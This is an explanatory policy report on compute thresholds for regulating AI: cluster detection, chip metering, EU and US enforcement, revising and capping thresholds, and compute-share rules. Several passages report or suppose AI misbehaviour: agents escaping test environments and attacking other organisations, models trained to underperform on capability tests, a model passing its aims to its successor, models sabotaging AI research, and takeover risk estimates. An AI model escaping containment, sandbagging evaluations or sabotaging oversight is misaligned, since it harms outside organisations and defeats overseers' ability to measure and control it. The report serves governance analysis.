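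Regulators could also map large computing clusters from company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or heat readings. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Mapping works best for clusters of that size, but a developer could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with only about 3,250 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The US executive order of 2023 required reports on clusters about 30 times larger, so a map drawn to that standard would miss many clusters large enough to cross the EU threshold.

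Electricity use gives a further clue, but a steady load may equally come from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity does better, and identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests on ten kinds of model. But if 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction, it would flag about 50 other jobs along with 9 or 10 of the training runs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

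The search is easier for the EU in one respect, because a developer that wants European customers has to offer them the model, and a very capable model from a company that has filed no notice is hard to overlook. A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to find.

### What the chips themselves could record

A reliable meter on each chip would remove much of this guesswork, because officials could read the number of operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults. The chip's low-level software can access the counters, so they are poor evidence when an owner wants to cheat.

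Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing compute. Cloud billing records are usable today, while secure on-chip metering still needs research and has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meters. On that estimate, a programme started now would reach wide coverage between 2032 and 2035 at the earliest, and chips already sold would still have no meters.

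Ansari argues that such meters don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. That is a more realistic goal, and nuclear inspectors work to a similar one. Until such meters are in use, regulators depend on what companies tell them. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, none of the EU, the United States or the UK had an independent technical means of confirming a declared compute figure.

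### Enforcement in the EU so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan notes. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this later deadline applies to most of the 33 models Epoch AI had listed above 10^25 FLOP.

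The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them on the 26th.) One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As publicly described, neither set was meant to check compute totals.

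In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, early notice would be less useful, because the Commission could learn about a model before training and still have little power over it until release.

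KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or found a breach by then, so its strongest powers remain untried.

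### Audits under US state laws

California's SB 53 does not require developers to hire an independent auditor. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose in its report on each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report serious dangers, and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized if a false statement is discovered, but these provisions don't require anyone to check its statements.

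New York's law largely follows California's, though New York's supervisory office should give the state more staff to examine what companies submit. In both states, developers work out for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations.

Some federal proposals go further, such as the June 2026 draft, which provides for licensed auditors. An auditor with access to job records could resolve a mismatch like the one in the worked example within days. But an audit that covers only whether a company follows its safety plan would not verify the compute figure, so a law that relies on a compute threshold should include those records in the audit.

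## Revising thresholds as AI changes

A fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year, because training methods keep improving and the largest training runs keep growing. An auditor can confirm that a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model, but not whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. Regulators therefore need a way to revise their thresholds, as do companies that set their own.

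### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that a given ability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier. Suppose also that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. If a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and has to keep covering the same ability, after three years it must fall to

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

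If it has to keep covering the same few leading developers instead, it must rise to

10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

which is more than 3,000 times higher.

A threshold that stayed at 10^25 FLOP would serve neither purpose. A model trained with just under that amount would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier, yet its developer would have no extra duties. If the largest training run at the start used 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would also eventually cover developers that used only about a hundredth of the leaders' compute.

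The estimate of a threefold gain may be too low. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold. The table shows how far a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to keep covering the same ability.

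| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of Epoch's range) | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold (Epoch's main estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold (bottom of the MIRI range) | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 50-fold (top of Epoch's range) | 2.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^19 |
| 60-fold (top of the MIRI range) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

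At the top of Epoch's range, a single A100 chip at top speed could reach the lowered threshold in about three days, so the rule would cover students and hobbyists. At the bottom, regulators would not need to lower the threshold. With a range this wide, no regulator could defend a particular number as the result of a calculation.

The uncertainty compounds, which is a good reason to revise the threshold often. Epoch's range implies dividing the threshold by anywhere from 1 to 7 after six months, and by anywhere from 1 to 125,000 after three years.

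A threshold that tracks the largest models is easier to project. If compute for the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the threshold would reach 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, a range that spans only a factor of about two. Epoch found that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests the trend could still break.

### Why the efficiency estimates differ so much

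Older estimates of how fast compute requirements fall also vary. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the period to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, but in price, so it reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods.

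To measure efficiency properly, researchers would have to train large models with and without each new method, in experiments called ablation studies. Erben and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models, but ask whether regulators could set money aside for a few targeted studies.

Regulators could also record the least compute with which any developer has achieved a particular dangerous ability. If that figure fell from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 18 months, efficiency for that ability would have improved about 4.6-fold a year, regardless of the average for AI as a whole. The record would be a poor predictor of the next improvement, because better algorithms usually arrive as separate innovations rather than at a steady pace. Keeping the record would also require someone to test models below the threshold.

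The estimates matter even to a regulator that only wants to track the leading AI developers. Erben and colleagues based their advice on the observation that compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Epoch's main estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would mean compute is no longer growing faster. Erben and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought it might force regulators to lower the threshold and add a condition about when a model was developed.

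A law could exempt older, weaker models by applying the lower threshold only to models trained after a certain date. This would complicate the rule, and the next efficient model might still fall below the new threshold.

### Wider access and stronger leaders

Better efficiency helps both small and large developers. Pilz and colleagues describe two simultaneous effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the leaders improve too.

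Their concept of efficiency covers everything that determines how much performance a dollar spent on compute buys, including the price of chips. They cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 every year.

If an ability now costs $100 million in compute, a company with $10 million could reach it in about 19 months, and a university group with $100,000 could reach it in a little under five years. By then, a leading company with $100 million could make that money go a thousand times as far as it does now, and would probably have found abilities that nobody has today.

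The example keeps every budget constant, as Pilz and colleagues do in their basic model. The gap could be wider in reality, because the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. But if a leading company publishes a model's parameters, everyone, including smaller developers, gets the model's abilities at once, and the company can't take them back.

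The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because smaller developers keep improving after the leaders have stopped. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more compute could add very little. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. A model that already gives a novice complete and correct instructions for making a known poison can't improve much on them, and a cheaper model that gives the same instructions is just as dangerous.

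If a compute threshold rises as leading developers use more compute, it stops covering new models with a dangerous ability just as more developers become able to build them. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should prepare before such an ability spreads. Leading developers would share what they learn about new dangers, and governments could then tighten controls on laboratory equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or pay the leading companies to use their stronger models for defence.

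Defending with a stronger model than the attacker's works better against some dangers than others. A company with the best model may be able to detect cyberattacks by people with weaker ones. But even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Where attackers have such an advantage, the researchers think governments may have to restrict the development or spread of the capability itself.

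### Other reasons to move a threshold

Erben and colleagues point out that a model that was once risky may stop being so because people have better defences, some of them built with AI. This is a reason to raise a compute threshold over time, or at least not to lower it as fast as efficiency gains alone would suggest. Regulators should ask for evidence that these defences exist, since several years without a disaster could be luck.

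Erben and colleagues would also raise a threshold if tests of the models above it repeatedly found very little risk. If a model shows significant risk, they want the regulator to document it thoroughly, including what happens after release. Tests may find little risk either because a model is harmless or because the tests are weak. Before raising a threshold because of such results, a regulator should check that the same tests detect a dangerous ability in a model known to have it.

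Another reason the researchers gave for advising the EU to move to 10^26 FLOP was that a regulator has the capacity to examine only so many models. This reason is weaker than the others because it has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are. If a shortage of staff justifies a higher threshold, a government can weaken the law by underfunding the office that enforces it. This is a practical concern in the EU, where the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement in October 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

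Finally, frequent changes are expensive for developers. A company may plan a model under one threshold and finish training it under another.

### How to organise the revisions

Erben and colleagues compare three main ways of revising a compute threshold, and suggest emergency changes and published forecasts as additions.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
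| Link to the largest known run | The threshold moves automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest run | Keeps up with growth in compute without a new decision | Ignores gains in efficiency, and one company can move it |
| Fixed reviews | The regulator consults experts and companies once or twice a year | Time to weigh evidence, and dates known in advance | Slow to react, and developers can time their runs around it |
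| Standing expert assessment | A permanent body follows the field and changes the threshold when needed | Fast, and builds up expertise | Costly, and developers don't know when a change will come |
| Emergency changes | The regulator acts at once after a breakthrough | Covers sudden jumps | Disrupts training that is already under way |
| Published forecasts | The regulator announces the range it expects, without being bound by it | Helps developers plan | May turn out wrong |

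A single company could easily move an automatic threshold, as Epoch's list from mid-2025 shows. The largest model with an estimate was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest estimate would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and five of the other 24 models with estimates exceeded that. Without Grok-3, the largest would have been Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold would then have been 1.5 × 10^25, and 18 of the 24 would have exceeded it. The rule's coverage of 13 models would therefore have depended on an outside estimate of one company's training run.

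A developer could exploit this by announcing an enormous training run, which would raise the threshold and free its smaller models from the rule. It could also keep the run secret to hold the threshold down and leave its rivals with more duties. Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across several leading models instead, which would make any one company's figure matter less.

A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would also exempt models that are not far behind the leading ones. If compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples, the leading models improve each year as much as they would from 15 times more compute alone. A developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only about ten months behind. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, the gap would be about eight months. Governments that rely on that interval to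 prepare defences would have to work quickly.

Reviews at fixed intervals let a regulator consider efficiency, danger and compute together. But the largest training runs roughly double in size every six months, so even a regulator that meets twice a year has to allow for growth between meetings. A threshold set to be right at the end of a six-month period will be about twice as high as it should be at the start. Companies may also hurry or delay a training run to get the threshold that suits them better, so a law should state which threshold applies to a run that is under way when the threshold changes.

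The JRC study contains two different recommendations. Its summary advises the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year, with help from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what evidence there is on efficiency. In the fourth chapter, however, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body. They expect permanent staff to notice trends that experts meeting only occasionally would miss, and think the benefit of responding faster probably outweighs the uncertainty for developers.

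The two recommendations are compatible if permanent staff follow the field while the threshold normally changes only on fixed dates. The summary comes close to this, since it would let an expert body such as the EU's AI Office call an extra review after a new development. Emergency changes would be for cases that can't wait, such as a new method that makes a dangerous ability ten times cheaper.

A regulator using this arrangement could also publish a forecast. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the growth rates in the study imply a threshold of 4 to 5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two. A developer planning a 10^27 FLOP run for the second year would then know that the run might well fall below the threshold, but that this was not guaranteed.

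### The EU's power to change its threshold

Changing a number in a law usually takes a new law, but Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act. Delegated acts change or add to non-essential parts of an EU law without the full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can't rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

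If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by half in three months and more than double in six. A Commission that wanted to revise the threshold twice a year would therefore have to propose each number well before it took effect and allow for growth in the meantime. For a single dangerous model, designation is more practical because it doesn't require changing the general threshold.

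According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" adopt acts amending the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary, but the two could have opposite effects. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability. More efficient hardware lets developers do larger training runs, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to keep pace with the most advanced models. The article doesn't state whether to raise or lower it, but the words "state of the art" and the Act's comparison with the most advanced models favour a threshold that keeps pace with those models.

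The same provision lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could keep the current compute threshold and add capability tests to the rules.

The Commission has considered changing the threshold for well over a year. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex wrote that at a September meeting the Commission would tell member states about its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws.

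An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the note moved the criteria for designating individual models down the list, among other items. This order is awkward because the Commission most needs designation while the threshold remains unrevised. It can already designate models under Annex XIII, but clearer criteria would make its decisions easier to predict.

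By April the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left it at 10^25. In November the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, discussed recent technical developments, but Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no change to the threshold. As of December 2026 it is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act to replace it.

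There are good reasons to keep 10^25, but the longer the Commission does so without an explanation, the harder its position is to reconcile with Article 51(3). It could publish a short review of how many models exceed the threshold, what tests of them have found, and why the number should stay or change. Developers would then know whether the Commission had made a decision about the threshold, which they can't tell if it leaves the number in place without comment.

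### Replacing tests without moving a capability threshold

Efficiency gains don't make a capability threshold outdated. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, applies to any model with the ability it describes, whether training took 10^24 FLOP or 10^27. OpenAI also uses fixed points of comparison, the tools of 2021 and its own research in 2024, which keep the standard from rising unnoticed as people get used to more capable AI.

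Capability tests go out of date. OpenAI retired two of its three main cybersecurity tests within about seven months, and each replacement needs its own score to indicate that a model may have reached the capability threshold. If the company chooses that score badly, it changes the threshold in practice, even though the written definition stays the same.

Suppose the indicative threshold on an old test was 80 per cent, and models that scored about 80 on it score about 35 on a harder replacement. The new threshold should then be about 35. Keeping it at 80 would let considerably more capable models through. Testers can make this comparison even after the old test has become too easy for the leading models, by running the new test on older models. An outside group should be able to repeat the comparison, so companies would have to keep the old test and access to the older models.

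The comparison works only if the two tests require similar skills. A test based on puzzles and one based on real software may rank models differently. If they do, no single score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold, and the company has to re-examine how a model could cause harm and use that to justify a new score.

### When a company rewrites its own policy

A company that sets its own thresholds can also relax them as its models get close to reaching them. It may have good reasons, because the people who wrote the original policy had less evidence. But it also has a commercial incentive, because it knows which of its products the old thresholds would delay.

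A company can weaken its policy by changing what it will do about a dangerous model, without changing the threshold for what counts as one. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

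Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. That could well be right, but a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic also had not shown that the dangers were smaller than it had thought when it made the pledge. Its reasoning is better understood as an argument for rules that apply to every company, because then a pause would not simply give the lead to a rival.

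The change also mattered because of its timing. Later that year, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This shows that a company can drop a pledge shortly before it might have applied, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic dropped its pledge because the threshold was near.

OpenAI moved towards stricter safety rules after its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The following month OpenAI said it would rewrite its rules, according to Axios. The attack happened during testing, so safeguards that began only at release would have come too late, whatever capability level the company had assigned. In such a case the company has to start its safeguards earlier, because lowering the threshold alone would not fix the problem.

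California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which lets outsiders judge the change. This makes it harder for a company to relax a rule quietly, but it doesn't stop the company from relaxing one for a bad reason.

A stronger rule would let a company tighten its policy at once but loosen it only after an outside body had examined the reasons, and only for models whose training began after the looser version was published. The company could still correct a needlessly strict threshold, but it would have to finish its current model under the old one. OpenAI's provision for relaxing safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model would not meet this rule, because OpenAI could apply it to a model it had already built.

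## Using thresholds to cap or slow development

Some researchers want governments to ban training above a certain amount of compute, not just examine the models that exceed it. Misjudging a model's danger by its compute does more harm under a cap than under a threshold that only triggers an examination, because a cap blocks harmless models before anyone can test them. Developers could still legally build a dangerous model just below the cap.

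Counting errors also matter more when a threshold is a cap than when it is a trigger. Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10^23 FLOP might actually use 1.6 × 10^24. If the threshold were a trigger, the developer could notify the regulator as a precaution. To be sure of staying under a cap, it would have to plan for no more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which halves the limit in practice.

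A cap also needs stricter rules about what compute to count. In distillation, the European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the "teacher" model, but Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes it. Without that rule, a developer could distill much of the ability of an existing model that used more compute than the cap allows into a new one.

### The proposed caps

The lowest cap comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* restated the plan in May 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of legal and hardware controls that would stop training above a threshold. The two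 highest caps are Aguirre's and the one in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would channel all frontier development through a single international body.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, and only these four included numbers.

| Proposal | Cap on training, in FLOP | Lower threshold, in FLOP | Cap on speed, in FLOP/s | Lower threshold for speed or cluster size |
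|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22: approval and monitoring | None | 16 H100 chips: monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25: licence | 10^19 | 10^17: licence |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25: report | 10^20 | 10^18: report |

Koopmanschap and Barten's table departs from the survey on one point. It describes Aguirre's lower thresholds as licensing requirements, but in his own text he asks developers only to report their figures. The table also lists 10^25 as a cap, which is doubtful. In its discussion of thresholds, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes it as a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows what was intended, but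 that discussion gives no reason for the number.

A briefing by the campaign group ControlAI also proposes requiring a licence to train models above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk before training.

### Why 10^24, and why 10^27

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains that it would have preferred to cap capability, but test results would come too late for a model that may be impossible to contain. MIRI also concedes that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's loss for fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly.

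MIRI therefore chose its cap of 10^24 FLOP as a precaution. A training run of that size costs about $1 million and uses less compute than was used to train DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI doesn't think today's leading models are dangerous in the relevant sense. But it thinks AI could plausibly carry out frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years, and it expected methods to improve during the one or two years the agreement would take to come into force. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

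The lower threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. Between the two thresholds, developers would need advance approval, and inspectors would check that they used only methods known before the agreement.

MIRI gave less weight to whether anyone could enforce these numbers. It calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would allow outside monitored facilities, would take 730 days to reach the cap. That assumes the chips run at full speed; at 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about five years. But the same cluster could pass the lower threshold in 18 days, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters that small. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that enforcement should be a central consideration. The commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence and said that, if so, no government could police the limit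 and a plan shouldn't depend on one doing so.

Aguirre set his training cap at 10^27 FLOP because that was more compute than had been used to train any AI system at the time, and he expects governments to adjust it as they learn more. Because the cap targets only superintelligence, he would use liability and safety regulation for AI closer to human ability. He accepts that only a quite low compute limit would stop systems capable of disrupting society. He also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system, which is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

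In his example of how the cap might begin, the US government would ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27. Companies operating in the United States would also register every run above 10^25.

No model had reached the cap when Aguirre proposed it, but some may already exceed it. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later.

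Neither number is based on evidence about where the danger begins. The thousandfold difference between them reflects how much useful AI each side would give up for a wider margin of safety. MIRI's cap would rule out any new general model as large as R1, whatever its purpose, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks the next few generations of models could be catastrophic. Aguirre's cap would mean giving up far less useful AI, but it would also provide much less protection.

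### What happens to a fixed cap

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, in a little over six years developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^27. If it falls to a sixth each year, that would take less than four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

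Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to lower it. If a model matched an earlier one's capabilities with less compute, the panel would reduce the cap. The panel would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

However, a lower cap is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance stops working for facilities with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, a limit they call the "enforcement breaking point". Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A company would need about 325,000 H100s to exceed Aguirre's cap in that time, but only 325 to exceed MIRI's. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's cap would therefore depend on sales records, informants and control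 of the chip supply.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if governments limit only compute, AI will keep improving through better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Their reasoning is sound if the cap has to last for decades, as they think it might, but a cap that long would require officials to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on.

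Other measures act on the chips. The MIRI treaty would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues add production quotas and offline licensing, in which each chip may perform a set number of operations before its owner needs a new licence. Manufacturers could add a basic version of this licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a skilled owner might tamper with it. A more secure version would need new hardware and several more years of research. Owners could also evade limits on single chips by splitting a large run into many small parts, so someone would still have to add up the compute used in all the parts.

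### Compute overhang

Critics of caps fear that AI progress would speed up sharply once a cap ended. While the cap kept developers from training larger models, chips would keep getting cheaper and methods would keep improving, so developers could catch up quickly afterward. This potential for rapid catch-up is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring it by how much developers could increase their training compute if the law let them.

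Suppose the largest training run would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, and a government caps it at its present size for two years. When the cap ends, developers could immediately do a run about 20 times larger. If the government had let the cap double every year, the jump would be about fivefold.

AI Impacts argues that an overhang leads to a leap only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been without the cap. If a cap stays in force and nobody evades it, the size of the overhang makes no difference to progress.

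Catching up may also be difficult. A company will probably do better with a 10^28 FLOP training run if it did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Slower progress means less revenue, less investment and less help from AI in research. AI Impacts expects developers to make up some of the lost progress but doesn't know how much.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger Felipe Calero (felipecalerof) worries more about timing. He thinks extra time is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are advanced enough for researchers to study the coming dangers but are not yet dangerous. A six-month pause before the window only postpones it, and an overhang could then move developers through it faster than if they had never paused. He would rather slow progress before the window and keep it slow until the preparations are complete.

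Calero also points out that an overhang makes a cap harder to enforce, because exceeding the limit gets cheaper, so more people can do it, and they gain more from doing so. But several years of restrictions might reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress, which would shrink the overhang. These are good reasons to avoid short pauses and to lift a cap gradually, but they don't show that a cap would make matters worse.

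### Minimum shares of compute

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes limits on how companies use their compute. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. The government would then let training resume under one of two longer-lasting rules.

One rule of this kind would require a company to use at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. A company with a million chips would have at most 50,000 left for training new models and other capabilities work. Auditors with the same access as employees would check these percentages. Companies would still earn money from their existing models, so the rule would cost them less than a pause.

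The rule measures how a company divides its compute, and companies could game it in several ways. For example, a customer could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back, so that work on the next model would count as outside use. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

A company could also describe capabilities research as safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell the two apart, so AI Futures Project relies on publication. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would fund the research and then have to share the results with its competitors. But researchers might then avoid using the company's newest methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the work less relevant to the models where it is needed. The proposal responds by starting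 the safety share at about 5 per cent, allowing some exceptions to publication, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

Another weakness is that a fixed share allows more compute as a company adds chips. If a company's stock of chips increased 3.3-fold a year, the remaining 5 per cent would equal its entire present stock in two and a half years. AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models, perhaps with Epoch's index, and adjust the shares. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and reviewing how the companies trained them.

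### Only older models for AI research

The alternative rule would restrict models by age, letting companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The newest models would usually reach the public before they could help build their successors. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage that work.

The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model handles tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model does. If it doubles once a year, the older model handles tasks about 60 per cent as long. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate dramatically might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

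Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model counts as AI research. A company might describe a research task as ordinary programming, or misuse an exception for safety work. AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. Companies that update their models continuously could also dispute when training finished. And better tools or more time to work can make an old model much more useful without changing its age.

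AI Futures Project calls both rules "imperfect proxies" because slowing AI down is meant to lower risk, and a company could obey either rule and still build its next model recklessly. Neither rule gives credit for a safer but less efficient design. With fixed shares, most of the extra time also comes at lower levels of capability, when it is worth less.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

The group's preferred rule would limit the risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed chance. A company could then move faster by making its work safer, for instance by withdrawing a model that had tried to pass its own aims to its successor.

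AI Futures Project illustrates the ceiling with invented but specific numbers. Suppose it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts at almost everything. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent without the rule, and think the United States could reduce it to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly 1 per cent per company per month. If the risks are independent, the total over 18 months is

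1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

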